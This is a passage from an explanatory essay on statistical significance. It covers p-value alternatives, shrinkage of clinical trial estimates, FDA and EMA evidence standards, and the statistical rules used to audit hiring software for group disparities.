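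To fill the gap left by the ban, one group reported a "c-value", a p-value calculated by resampling the data. Others may have run the usual tests and deleted them before publication, since their first descriptions of their results often matched what a test would have shown. Lakens (2016) complained that readers could no longer judge how precise an estimate was, but praised one paper from after the ban, for which researchers had planned eight studies with enough power to find the effect they were interested in. They found nothing, and concluded that any effect was very small. They could draw that conclusion because they had planned the studies well, and could have drawn it with p-values too.

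Sports scientists tried a different replacement, called magnitude-based inference. The researcher sets a range of effects too small to matter, usually 0.2 standard deviations either side of zero. A spreadsheet then gives the chances that the true effect is harmful, trivial or beneficial, and attaches a label. A benefit is "possible" if its chance is 25% to 75%, "likely" at 75% to 95%, and "very likely" at 95% to 99.5%. The effect is "unclear" if the chances of harm and benefit are both above 5%.

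Suppose a trial of a new warm-up, with 10 athletes in each group, finds an improvement of 0.6 standard deviations with a standard error of about 0.45. The estimate is 0.9 standard errors above the 0.2 limit. The spreadsheet would turn this into an 81% chance of a worthwhile benefit and a chance of harm just under 5%, and would therefore label the warm-up "likely" beneficial. An ordinary test gives a p-value of about 0.2, and the 95% interval runs from −0.3 to 1.5. The 81% is a valid posterior probability only under a flat prior, which few coaches would accept for a new warm-up.

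*Systematic review of the use of “magnitude-based inference” in sports science and medicine* (Lohse, Sainani and colleagues, 2020) covers 232 papers that used the method. The median study had 10 people per group and ran 30 tests related to its main question. In 43% of the papers, the authors claimed an effect if it was at least "likely", and in 38% they accepted "possible". None set a higher threshold. With typical group sizes of 8 to 15, a "likely" effect appears in 12% to 22% of comparisons when the true effect is zero, and a "possible" one in 22% to 45%. Across 30 independent tests, even the 12% rate gives a 98% chance of at least one false alarm.

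Almost half of the papers also contained ordinary significance tests, and where the two methods disagreed, authors often emphasised the more favourable one. In a study of how the timing of protein intake affects the body, the p-value for a difference between groups was 0.23, but the authors concluded that timing can matter because the other method gave "likely" increases. One of the method's supporters had openly promoted this advantage, telling researchers with small studies that "You can get your stuff into press".

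Lohse and colleagues call this a natural experiment and say it gives no evidence that moving away from p-values makes researchers less prone to yes-or-no thinking. The experiment is limited because researchers chose the method themselves, and those with small studies had the most to gain from it. The method's labels also supplied new thresholds, much looser than 0.05, so sports scientists never really tried working without thresholds. The episode does show that a sensible idea, comparing an interval with the smallest important difference, can easily turn into another set of verdicts.

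### How to settle the question

Lytsy and colleagues want researchers to develop a standard, validated questionnaire, which would at least make studies comparable. Measuring decisions would be better. Researchers could simulate trials with a known true effect, then randomly assign doctors to see the results in one of several forms. One group might see a p-value and the word "significant" or "not significant", another an estimate and interval, and a third the same interval with the smallest important difference marked on it. The doctors would choose a treatment or ask for more data, and the researchers would count the simulated deaths that resulted.

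The trials should vary in size and have p-values both close to 0.05 and well away from it. Half of each group should first have a short lesson on reading the format they will see. That would test whether teaching people to ignore significance changes their conclusions, which Coulson could not test. If each doctor makes one choice, and about 60% choose correctly with p-values and 65% with intervals, researchers would need nearly 1,500 doctors per format for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They could then estimate the difference to within about 3.5 percentage points either way. The largest study in the review had 1,839 participants in total.

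Such an experiment would test readers but not authors, who also have career incentives. To test authors, journals could randomly assign accepted trials to one of two editorial policies. Under one, authors would write their conclusions as they do now. Under the other, they would have to leave out the word "significant" and state whether the interval includes differences large enough to matter. People who did not know which policy applied would then classify the conclusions, as Hemming and colleagues did. If the new policy reduced the share of non-significant trials reported as "no difference" from 56% to 30%, about 55 non-significant trials under each policy would give an 80% chance of detecting the reduction. Hemming and colleagues found 50 suitable trials in only four journals and stopped looking when they had enough.

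## What significance does in clinical trials and drug approval

Experiments on readers show how people interpret p-values, but not how often those interpretations are right, because researchers usually invent the results they show to readers. Medicine has enough real trials to measure this. Its doctors, regulators and journal editors also each use p-values for a different purpose.

### What p-values have meant in 23,551 trials

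In *A New Look at P Values for Randomized Clinical Trials*, van Zwet, Gelman and colleagues calculated z for each of the 23,551 Cochrane trials mentioned earlier by dividing the estimated effect on the main outcome by its standard error. They were more interested in the true effect divided by the standard error, which they call the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR). The SNR determines a trial's actual power, but nobody can observe it for a single trial.

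They could still estimate how it varies across trials, because chance turns one ratio into the other in a known way:

$$z = \text{SNR} + \text{noise},$$

where the noise follows a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1. If every treatment were useless, all the SNRs would be zero, and the z values would have a standard deviation of 1 too. The actual z values are much more spread out, and the method attributes the extra spread to real effects. Since the noise adds exactly 1 to the variance (the square of the standard deviation), subtracting 1 from the variance of the z values gives the variance of the SNRs.

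The researchers described the z values with a mixture of four normal curves centred on zero. The largest, covering 32% of the trials, had a standard deviation of 1.17. Squaring that and subtracting 1 leaves 0.37, so the SNRs in this group have a standard deviation of 0.61. The SNRs in the other three groups have standard deviations of 1.42, 2.16 and 5.64. The researchers then drew a million SNRs from the mixture, adding noise to each to simulate a trial and fresh noise to simulate an exact repeat. Because they knew the true SNR behind every simulated result, they could sort the results by p-value and count how often each kind was misleading.

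The median power was 13%, which corresponds to an SNR of 0.83. A trial designed for 80% power has an SNR of 2.8 if the treatment has the effect its designers hoped for. If standard errors came out roughly as planned, the typical treatment therefore had about 30% of the hoped-for effect. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (van Zwet, Schwab and Senn, 2021) points out that the sample size calculations need not have been wrong, since good treatments are hard to find. *How large should the next study be?* (van Zwet and Goodman, 2022) also attributes the shortfall to researchers with limited money and patients, who often assume an optimistic effect so that they can run a smaller trial.

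| p-value | Median exaggeration ratio | 95% intervals that contain the true effect | Estimates in the right direction | Exact repeats significant in the same direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 1.67 | 97% | 79% | 15% |
| 0.05 to 0.1 | 1.74 | 94% | 91% | 26% |
| 0.01 to 0.05 | 1.56 | 90% | 95% | 37% |
| 0.005 to 0.01 | 1.41 | 87% | 98% | 48% |
| 0.001 to 0.005 | 1.35 | 87% | 99% | 58% |
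| below 0.001 | 1.16 | 89% | nearly 100% | 86% |

In these results, significance tests were a fairly good guide to the direction of an effect, which supports the three-decision reading, but a poor guide to its size. Half of the estimates with p-values between 0.01 and 0.05 were at least 56% too large, and a quarter were at least 181% too large. Nothing changes abruptly at 0.05, since results with p-values just above it had the right direction 91% of the time.

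The table also shows a problem with the proposal to simply replace p-values with intervals. Across all the trials, the 95% intervals contained the true effect about 95% of the time, as intended. But readers pay most attention to striking results, and among the significant ones the intervals missed the true effect 11% of the time. Publishing every trial and abolishing the significance threshold would not prevent this, because a large z is partly due to good luck. Effects were exaggerated slightly more in trials with p-values between 0.05 and 0.1 than in those with p-values just below 0.05. Readers therefore need an estimate that allows for luck.

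A non-significant result in a second trial is weak evidence against the first. Van Zwet and Goodman used about 46,000 Cochrane studies and found that if a trial's p-value is exactly 0.05, an identical repeat has only a 29% chance of being significant in the same direction. To raise that chance to 80%, the new trial would need more than 16 times as many patients, or at least 3.5 times as many if the first p-value was 0.005.

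All these figures describe a typical Cochrane trial. They apply to a particular trial only if there is no advance reason to think its SNR differs from that of a trial picked at random from the database. van Zwet and colleagues call such trials exchangeable with the database. They acknowledge that the database is not a random sample of all trials, because a trial is included when someone reviews the treatment it tested. The table may be too pessimistic about a large trial of a drug that did well in earlier studies, since such a trial probably has a higher SNR than most, and too optimistic about a small trial of a treatment that seemed unlikely to work.

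The method also assumes that small SNRs are more common than large ones and that each estimate is unbiased. The second assumption is doubtful because the database probably contains some selectively published and analysed results. Van Zwet and colleagues note that, if so, the true power is even lower than 13% and the exaggeration is greater.

### ANDROMEDA-SHOCK

In septic shock, an infection makes blood pressure fall so far that organs begin to fail. Doctors give fluids and drugs to restore circulation, and many judge whether they have given enough by measuring lactate, which builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. Capillary refill time is a simpler sign. The doctor presses a fingertip until it turns pale, then counts the seconds until the colour returns.

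ANDROMEDA-SHOCK, a trial that Hernández and colleagues published in *JAMA* in 2019, randomly assigned 424 patients to treatment guided by either capillary refill or lactate. Within 28 days, 34.9% of the capillary refill group and 43.4% of the lactate group had died. The hazard ratio was 0.75, with an interval from 0.55 to 1.02 and a p-value of 0.06. (The invented trial has the same figures, though its 0.75 is a risk ratio.) The investigators concluded that the capillary refill strategy "did not reduce all-cause 28-day mortality", although the data fitted a hazard ratio of 0.56 as well as they fitted no effect.

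van Zwet and colleagues re-analysed the result as if they knew nothing about the trial except that it was a typical member of the Cochrane database. On the logarithmic scale that statisticians use for ratios, the estimate is −0.29 with a standard error of 0.16, so z is −1.81. Each of the four groups in the mixture acts as a prior centred on zero and pulls the estimate towards zero by its own amount, using the same formula that halved the sceptic's estimate for the invented trial. The final estimate is an average of the four, with more weight on the groups in which a z of −1.81 would be less surprising.

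This shrinkage moves the hazard ratio from 0.75 to 0.84, with an interval from 0.62 to 1.07. The probability that the strategy reduces deaths is 91%, compared with 96% under a flat prior. Zampieri and colleagues got similar results in a separate Bayesian re-analysis, published in 2020, with priors ranging from optimistic to pessimistic. But the mixture used to calculate the 91% figure gives only a 22% chance that the true hazard ratio was as low as the 0.75 observed in the trial.

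The follow-up, ANDROMEDA-SHOCK-2, appeared in *JAMA* in October 2025 and analysed 1,467 patients in 19 countries. Within 28 days, 26.5% of patients died with the capillary refill strategy and 26.6% with usual care. The hazard ratio was 0.99, with an interval from 0.81 to 1.21.

The trial nevertheless met its main goal, which combined survival, time on life support and time in hospital. The investigators compared every patient in one group with every patient in the other. The patient who lived longer won the comparison. If survival did not separate them, the winner was the one who needed life support for less time, and if they were still tied, the one who left hospital sooner. Patients in the capillary refill group won 48.9% of the comparisons and lost 42.1%, a ratio of 1.16 (1.02 to 1.33, p = 0.04). Most of the advantage came from less time on life support.

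The second trial did not clearly contradict the first on mortality. A test of the difference between their hazard ratios gives a p-value of about 0.14, and pooling them gives a hazard ratio of 0.91, with an interval from 0.77 to 1.08. The pooling is rough, because the second trial used a more elaborate treatment plan and compared it with usual care instead of with lactate. The second trial was only 3.5 times the size of the first. Van Zwet and Goodman calculated that a trial aimed at repeating the mortality result would have needed nearly 7,000 patients.

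The first trial gave doctors in 2019 no good grounds for concluding that the treatment "did not reduce mortality", although the second trial later found something close to that. A doctor who accepted the first trial's hazard ratio of 0.75 would have expected too large a benefit, since 0.75 lies outside the second trial's interval. The shrunken estimate of 0.84 lies inside it. The chance that a trial of the second one's size would show so little effect on deaths was about 7% under the flat prior and about 17% under the shrinkage analysis. The second trial's result therefore fits the shrinkage analysis better, but one case is far too few to rank the methods.

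The exact probability hardly mattered for the choice of treatment, because pressing a fingertip costs nothing and the evidence favoured it. In 2021 the international Surviving Sepsis Campaign suggested using capillary refill time alongside other measures, but labelled the recommendation weak and based on low-quality evidence. That seems about right, and waiting for significance would have done little to protect patients. Doctors who followed the suggestion probably caused no deaths by doing so and may have shortened some patients' time on life support, and the suggestion did not prevent the larger trial.

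### Why drug regulators asked for two trials

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug works. For decades the FDA normally expected two trials with significant results. A two-sided test at 0.05 gives a useless drug a 2.5% chance of appearing beneficial. If the two trials are independent, the chance that it appears beneficial in both is 0.025 × 0.025, or about 0.06% (Prasad and Makary, 2026, *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*).

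How much this matters depends on how many of the drugs work. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 drugs work and each trial has 90% power.

| Rule | Useless drugs that pass (of 900) | Working drugs that pass (of 100) | Share of passing drugs that are useless |
|---|---|---|---|
| One significant trial | 23 | 90 | 20% |
| Two significant trials | 0.6 | 81 | 0.7% |
| One trial as large as both together, at the matching stricter level | 0.6 | 91 | 0.6% |

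If half of the drugs tested work, only 2.7% of those that pass a single trial are ineffective, so a second trial has far fewer ineffective drugs to screen out.

The last row shows that a single trial can let through as few useless drugs as two trials, and miss fewer working ones, if it has as many patients as the two combined and a two-sided significance level of 0.00125. But adding patients does not correct flaws in a trial's design, such as side effects that let patients guess which drug they are taking. A second trial of the same design would share the flaw, so two trials that differ in the patients they enroll or the outcomes they measure are more convincing than an exact repeat, as the FDA points out.

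Prasad and Makary, then two of the FDA's most senior officials, announced in February 2026 that one trial plus confirmatory evidence would be the new default. That evidence can come from sources such as studies of how the drug works or trials in a related disease. They argue that drug developers no longer test inert substances blindly, because laboratories now establish how a drug acts before the main trial begins. In terms of the table, they think more of the drugs work. They also say a pivotal trial costs $30 million to $150 million, and note that two trials can both mislead if they compare the drug with an outdated treatment.

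The FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs was a smaller change than the announcement suggested. US law has allowed approval on one trial with confirmatory evidence since 1997. Kaplan (2026) found in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* that from 2017 the most common number of studies behind a new drug was one. Al-Faruque (2026) reported in *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* that former FDA officials objected to how the agency developed and announced the policy. A critic in BioSpace's *FDA’s One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* warned that in common conditions such as diabetes, even one large trial may not reveal all of a drug's benefits and risks.

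In June 2026 the FDA put the policy into a revised draft, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), which is more cautious than the announcement. A company with one trial will generally need either strong confirmatory evidence, such as trials of closely related drugs, or a "highly persuasive" trial. A highly persuasive trial needs an important outcome, thorough follow-up and consistent results in different kinds of patient. Latham & Watkins' *FDA Revises Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) contrasts this with a 2023 draft, under which weaker trials simply needed more confirmatory evidence. Comments closed in September 2026, and the text was still a draft in early December.

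The draft also makes approval less dependent on the 0.05 threshold, describing a one-sided level of 0.025 as common but not required. The FDA may ask for a stricter level when there is little prior reason to expect a drug to work, for the reason the table shows. It may accept a looser one for a rare or deadly disease with no good treatment, provided that the company justifies the level and agrees on it with the agency in advance. Lakens and colleagues similarly recommended that researchers justify their significance level before collecting data.

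The European Medicines Agency has accepted applications based on a single trial since 2001, provided the statistical evidence is "considerably stronger than p<0.05", according to Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply*. In September 2026 the agency's leaders argued against making one trial a "rigid, default position". The European condition is statistically sounder because it makes up for at least part of the protection lost with the second trial. Under the American draft, that protection depends on how often officials insist on a stricter significance level.

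Significance is not enough for approval under either system. The FDA must also judge that the effect is large enough to matter to patients and that the drug's benefits outweigh its risks. It makes these judgements from the estimate, its interval and the safety data. A significant effect in a large trial may still be too small for approval, though even a small effect can count when the outcome is something like survival.

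Some trials aim to show that a new drug is not much worse than an old one. If both drugs do equally well, both may have worked in those patients, or neither may have. The result is persuasive only if earlier trials consistently found a large effect for the old drug in similar patients.

### The FDA's guidance on Bayesian trials

In January 2026 the agency published another draft, FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), which explains how a company can base its main claim on a posterior probability. In June the FDA was still citing it as a draft. A typical rule declares success if

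$$\Pr(d > a) > c,$$

where d is the true effect, a is the smallest effect that would count as a benefit and c is the required probability. The company and the FDA have to agree on a, c and the prior before the trial, and the draft describes several ways of choosing them.

One option is to set a at zero and choose c so that a trial of a useless drug succeeds no more than 2.5% of the time. For a simple trial, this makes the Bayesian analysis equivalent to a significance test. With a flat prior, c is 97.5%, and the invented trial just fails because its posterior probability is 97%. With the sceptical prior, a z of 1.96 corresponds to a posterior probability of 92%, so c falls to 92%. The trial's posterior probability also falls, to 91%, and it just fails again, because the lower c cancels the effect of the sceptical prior. This calibration is more useful in complicated trials that change course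 as data arrive.

Ji (2026) reports in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* that the biostatistician Frank Harrell objects to calibration altogether. Harrell thinks that decision-makers need the probability that a drug works, and that tying this probability to long-run error rates only causes confusion. Supporters of calibration could answer that a company helps to choose the prior, and that the 2.5% limit protects the public if the prior is too optimistic.

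The draft also allows the FDA and a company to drop the 2.5% limit and interpret the posterior probability directly. A posterior probability of 98% then means a 2% chance that the drug does not work, and officials decide whether that is low enough for the disease in question. The trial's result then depends heavily on the prior. If c were 97.5%, the invented trial would fail under the flat and sceptical priors and pass under the hopeful one. If a company borrows information from earlier studies, the FDA therefore wants it to justify their relevance and show how the result changes under other priors.

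Such borrowing helped Rebyota, a treatment made from donated stool to prevent a gut infection from recurring, win FDA approval in 2022. The main analysis of its last-stage trial formally included data from an earlier trial. The agency also sees a use for sceptical priors, for example when several related drugs have failed, but says they have not been standard practice.

Finally, a company can set the threshold *a* above zero, so that the benefit has to outweigh the drug's known risks, or it can choose the rule that minimises expected loss. The FDA describes the losses as the consequences of approving a drug that does not work and of rejecting one that does. The decision theorists' proposal therefore appears in an official document, though only in one short passage with no worked example.

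### What medical journals require

CONSORT 2025, by Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, is the current version of a checklist that many medical journals expect reports of randomised trials to follow. For every main and secondary outcome, authors should report the result in each group and the estimated effect with its precision, such as a 95% interval. None of its items calls for a p-value. For outcomes like death, authors should give both relative and absolute effects, such as the risk ratio of 0.75 and the difference of 5 percentage points. They should also say where readers can find the trial's protocol and analysis plan, and report and explain any outcomes or analyses they added later.

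The *New England Journal of Medicine* still prints p-values, but only where the trial's plan controlled the risk of false positives. *New Guidelines for Statistical Reporting in the Journal* (Harrington, D'Agostino and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this rule with a trial in which omega-3 fatty acids did not significantly reduce the main outcomes. Two secondary outcomes would have had p-values below 0.05, but the trial's paper gave only their hazard ratios and confidence intervals. Authors must also warn readers that such intervals are not adjusted for the number of comparisons, and so cannot establish that a treatment works. Without that warning, a reader could check whether each interval includes 1, which would repeat the significance tests that the editors had removed.

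These rules make it harder to hide a failed outcome or promote a lucky one, but they have less effect on the conclusions that authors draw. The 2019 report of ANDROMEDA-SHOCK gave the hazard ratio and its interval, yet still stated that the treatment did not reduce mortality. Most of the non-significant trials that Hemming and colleagues examined were reported in the same way. Under CONSORT, the interpretation should be consistent with the results, but editors and reviewers have to enforce this.

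### Approving a drug and treating a patient

If the ANDROMEDA-SHOCK figures had come from a company with an expensive new drug for septic shock, the FDA would, under the usual rule, have turned the drug down for now or asked for another trial. That would have been reasonable, because approval is hard to reverse and accepting a p-value of 0.06 after the fact would encourage other companies to submit weak evidence.

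A doctor choosing in 2019 whether to guide treatment by lactate or by the fingertip test was in a different position from a drug regulator. Both methods were already available, nobody stood to profit from the choice, and the patient needed treatment that day by one or the other. A result of "not significant" didn't settle which to use. Only habit would have made it a reason to keep the older method, which had the worse results. The doctor needed the best estimate of each method's effect, after allowing for chance, along with its costs and side effects.

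Doctors still need that estimate after a drug is approved, but approval makes the published one less reliable. The FDA mostly approves drugs with significant results, so their published effects tend to be too large. If a single typical Cochrane trial found a benefit of 5 percentage points with a p-value of 0.03, van Zwet's shrinkage method would reduce the estimate to about 3.3 points. With a p-value of 0.0005, the method would reduce it only to 3.9. Strict evidence standards therefore help doctors as well as regulators, because they make the published effects less exaggerated.

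Correcting an estimate from 5 points to 3.3, like applying the sceptical prior, can lead a doctor to decide against a drug with serious side effects. The regulator could still have been right to approve the drug, since some patients will tolerate it better than others or be more likely to die without it.

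## How audits of automated decision systems test for disparities

Auditors of automated decision systems usually have to work with records of decisions the software has already made, about people who were not randomly assigned to groups. Drug regulators, by contrast, can require a randomised trial before approving a product. Auditors compare how the groups fared and apply a rule to decide whether the difference needs explaining. Most of these rules come from American discrimination cases and guidelines of the 1970s. Some are based only on the size of the difference and others only on whether chance could have produced it, so they can lead to opposite conclusions about the same records.

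### Selection rates and error rates

Most audits of hiring tools compare selection rates. If software recommends 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women for interview, the rates are 30% and 20%. The gap is 10 percentage points, and the women's impact ratio, their selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group, is 0.67. An auditor can calculate these figures knowing only who applied, which group each applicant belonged to and whom the software recommended.

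Other audits compare error rates, which requires knowing what the right decision would have been. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, the software had labelled 45% of Black people and 23% of white people as higher risk. The software's developer replied that a "high risk" label was about equally accurate for both groups. Both claims were correct. When groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect predictor generally cannot have both equal error rates and equally accurate labels across those groups.

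Employers seldom find out how well the people they rejected would have done the job, so auditors of hiring tools can rarely calculate error rates that depend on this information. Raghavan and Kim point out in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* that developers have more information while building a model than a court has afterwards, and could test it in more ways.

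### The four-fifths rule

The best-known rule for judging selection rates is that no group's rate should be below four-fifths of the highest group's. Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, trace the rule to guidance issued in California in 1972. They found no official reason for the figure, but one account from the time describes two compromises. The drafters wanted a statistical test, but the staff who would enforce the guidance could not carry one out. Some drafters favoured a cutoff of 70% and others 90%, so they settled on 80%.

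Federal agencies adopted the four-fifths rule in 1978 in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. One of them, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), enforces federal law against discrimination at work. It faced up to 80,000 investigations a year and needed a quick way to find the serious cases.

In an example from the EEOC's *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines Interpretation and Clarification (Questions and Answers)*, an employer hires 60% of white applicants, 51% of Black applicants, 48% of Hispanic applicants and 45% of American Indian applicants. Dividing each rate by 60% gives impact ratios of 0.85 for Black applicants, 0.80 for Hispanic applicants and 0.75 for American Indian applicants, and only the last is below 0.8.

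The agencies did not intend the rule to settle every case. Under the official text (EEOC, 2024), a ratio below 0.8 may not count as adverse impact when the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant. A ratio above 0.8 may still count when the difference is significant "in both statistical and practical terms". Suppose an employer rejects anyone with an arrest record, which rules out 10% of Hispanic people and 4% of other white people. The selection rates are 90% and 96%, so the ratio is 0.94, well above 0.8. But Hispanic applicants are two and a half times as likely to be rejected, and the agencies said they would treat that as an adverse impact.

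The agencies chose not to rely mainly on significance tests because such tests have little power when an employer makes few selections. The four-fifths rule avoids that problem because it does not account for chance.

### Two or three standard deviations

Courts took a different approach, which began with juries. In Texas, commissioners appointed by a judge drew up the lists from which grand juries were chosen. Rodrigo Partida, a Mexican American convicted in Hidalgo County, argued that the commissioners had left out people like him. The county's population was 79.1% Mexican American, but only 339 of the 870 people summoned over 11 years were. In *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), the Supreme Court compared this with what random selection would produce. The expected number was 688, with a standard deviation of

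$$\sqrt{870 \times 0.791 \times 0.209} \approx 12.$$

The shortfall of 349 people was about 29 standard deviations. The Court said in a footnote that a difference of more than "two or three standard deviations" would make a social scientist doubt that the selection was random.

The Supreme Court's range of "two or three standard deviations" is imprecise. Two standard deviations correspond to a two-sided p-value of about 0.05, and three to about 0.003. The choice between them did not matter in the Texas case, but it can in closer cases. In a 1983 Louisiana appeal, *Hanson Joseph Boykins v. Ross Maggio, Jr., Warden, Louisiana State Penitentiary*, the judges expected 27 of 192 jurors to be Black and found 17. They calculated the difference as two standard deviations, where the Supreme Court's range gives the least guidance.

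A few months after *Castaneda*, the Supreme Court applied the same reasoning to hiring in *Hazelwood School District v. United States*. The government accused a suburban St Louis school district of discriminating against Black teachers. The district had hired 405 teachers over two school years, 15 of them Black. In the city and county together, 15.4% of teachers were Black, so the expected number of Black hires was 62 and the shortfall was more than six standard deviations. Without the city, which was trying to maintain a teaching staff that was half Black, the figure was 5.7%, so the expected number was 23 and the shortfall was less than two standard deviations. The Court sent the case back for the lower courts to decide which comparison was right.

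An auditor of hiring software has to choose which people to compare, and no statistical test can make that choice. Comparing only applicants leaves out people who never applied. If an advertising system showed job ads mostly to men, the screening software could select male and female applicants at equal rates while women still got few of the jobs.

Auditors comparing two groups of applicants usually divide the gap between the selection rates by its standard error, the same calculation applied to death rates in the invented trial. For small groups, they can instead use Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability that choosing the same number of people at random would split them between the groups at least as unevenly. Raghavan and Kim report that courts have used Fisher's test and the chi-squared test, which is closely related to the z calculation, with cutoffs of 10%, 5% or 1%.

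### Two audits on which the rules disagree

Suppose one auditor examines a small firm's screening software and another examines the system of a very large employer.

| | Small firm | Large employer |
|---|---|---|
| Selected from group A | 20 of 40 (50%) | 25,000 of 50,000 (50%) |
| Selected from group B | 7 of 20 (35%) | 24,000 of 50,000 (48%) |
| Impact ratio | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| Four-fifths rule | Fails | Passes |
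| Gap (95% interval) | 15 points (−11 to 41) | 2 points (1.4 to 2.6) |
| z | 1.1 | 6.3 |
| p-value | 0.26 | about 1 in 4 billion |
| Two or three standard deviations | Not reached | Exceeded |

The small firm fails the four-fifths rule, but its result could easily be due to chance. If the firm had chosen its 27 successful applicants at random, 7 or fewer would have come from group B about 20% of the time, and 11 or more about as often. Fisher's exact test adds these two probabilities to give a p-value of 0.41. These are also the only outcomes that fail the four-fifths rule, since group A's ratio is below 0.8 when 11 or more come from group B. Random selection with these numbers would therefore fail the rule 41% of the time. If the firm had selected one more person from group B and one fewer from group A, the ratio would have been 0.84 and it would have passed.

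These results do not rule out a disparity. Even if the software selected 50% of one group and 35% of the other in the long run, an audit of 60 people would find a significant difference only about 20% of the time. The interval runs from an 11-point advantage for group B to a 41-point disadvantage, so the auditor knows very little about the software and should say so. The Guidelines suggest looking at a longer period or at results from the same procedure elsewhere.

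The large employer's result is not due to chance, but the p-value does not show whether it matters. If group B had been selected at group A's rate, 1,000 more of its members would have got through. How serious that harm is depends on what they lost and why. The four-fifths rule does not show this either, since the software could have rejected 4,000 more people from group B before the ratio of selection rates fell to 0.8.

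### What a disparity establishes in law

An impact ratio below 0.8 does not prove that hiring software discriminates unlawfully, and a higher ratio does not make it legally safe, although many people who build or buy the software believe otherwise. Raghavan and Kim conclude that a ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a court to find a disparate impact, the legal term for a neutral-looking practice that falls more heavily on one group. A finding of disparate impact does not by itself decide the case.

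The Supreme Court recognised disparate-impact claims in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), in which a power company required a high school diploma or a passing score on an intelligence test for jobs where neither was significantly related to performance. In 1991, Congress wrote this kind of claim into Title VII, the employment section of the Civil Rights Act. Plaintiffs must first show, usually with statistics, that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity. If that defence succeeds, plaintiffs can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

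The numbers in an audit are therefore relevant mainly to the first stage. Even a tiny p-value shows only that chance is a poor explanation for a gap. It does not show whether the software caused the gap or measures something the job requires, or whether a fairer version was available.

In a real case similar to the large employer's, Boston's police department tested officers' hair for cocaine and other drugs for several years. About 1.3% of Black officers' tests were positive, compared with 0.3% of white officers' tests, so the ratio of the pass rates was 0.99. In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), a federal appeals court held that the difference was statistically significant and that this was enough for the first stage, regardless of the four-fifths rule. The court sent the case back for consideration of the city's justification and possible alternatives, without ruling on whether the test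 was lawful.

The belief that 0.8 is a legal limit comes partly from computer scientists. Watkins and Chen describe how researchers turned the rule of thumb into a formula, under which a data set "has disparate impact" if the ratio of selection rates is at or below 0.8. Developers then built the formula into widely used software for measuring fairness. The formula leaves out the exceptions for small numbers and for small but significant differences, as well as the employer's chance to justify the practice. A court could therefore still rule against a developer who adjusts a model until the ratio reaches 0.81.

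### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City was the first place to require regular bias audits of commercial hiring software. Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, requires employers that screen candidates with an "automated employment decision tool" to have had the tool audited by an independent auditor within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that they use the tool.

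The city's rules require the auditor to calculate selection rates and impact ratios for men and women, for each racial or ethnic category, and for each combination of sex and race. The federal agencies did not require employers to compare these combinations, such as Black women with white men. The city's rules don't cover age or disability.

Many tools give candidates a score instead of a yes or no. For these, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median for all candidates. This can miss differences among the top candidates, who are often the only ones an employer interviews. Suppose two equally large groups have the same average score, but the scores of one are 20% less spread out. Half of each group is above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only about the top 1.5% of candidates, about 2.3% of the group with more varied scores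 get interviews but only 0.6% of the other, a ratio of 0.27.

Local Law 144 does not set a minimum impact ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without violating it, although the figure might help someone sue under another law.

An auditor may leave a group out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, but must explain why and still report the group's size and selection rate. The 2% threshold is a poor test of whether a group has enough people to study. In an audit of 300 candidates, the auditor must report an impact ratio for a group of 6, though changing the decision for one person would move the group's selection rate by 17 percentage points. In an audit of a million candidates, the auditor may leave out a group of 19,000.

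The rules do not require a confidence interval or a p-value beside the ratios. They mention statistical significance only where they let auditors use test data if there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit, and they do not define the phrase. When groups are small, chance alone can produce alarming ratios. Suppose a tool selects half of all applicants regardless of group, and an audit covers 14 combinations of sex and race with 50 people in each. The highest selection rate among the groups will typically be about 62% and the lowest about 38%, which gives an impact ratio of about 0.6. The summary must give the number of people in each group, so a reader who knows how can calculate the uncertainty, but few job applicants will do so.

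Employers can also share an audit that combines data from several users of the same tool. The sample is larger, but the combined ratio may differ from the ratio at the firm where a person is applying.

Few employers appear to have published audit reports or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students check the websites of 391 employers, and they found reports from 18 and notices from 13. The researchers could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because an employer need not publish an audit if the law does not cover its tool, and employers largely decide that for themselves. The law covers only tools that replace human judgement or substantially assist it, a condition defined narrowly in the city's rules.

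Nearly all the published audits had impact ratios above 0.8. That could mean that most hiring tools treat groups similarly, or that employers with worse results did not publish them. The 18 reports are therefore an unreliable guide to hiring software in general, just as a journal that prints only significant results is an unreliable guide to the effects of drugs.

In interviews with 16 people involved in the audits, published as *Auditing Work* (2024), Lara Groves and colleagues found that auditors had trouble getting data from employers and software companies, and that the law did not clearly define who counted as independent. Enforcement has also been weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's own auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies.

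### Federal enforcement in late 2026

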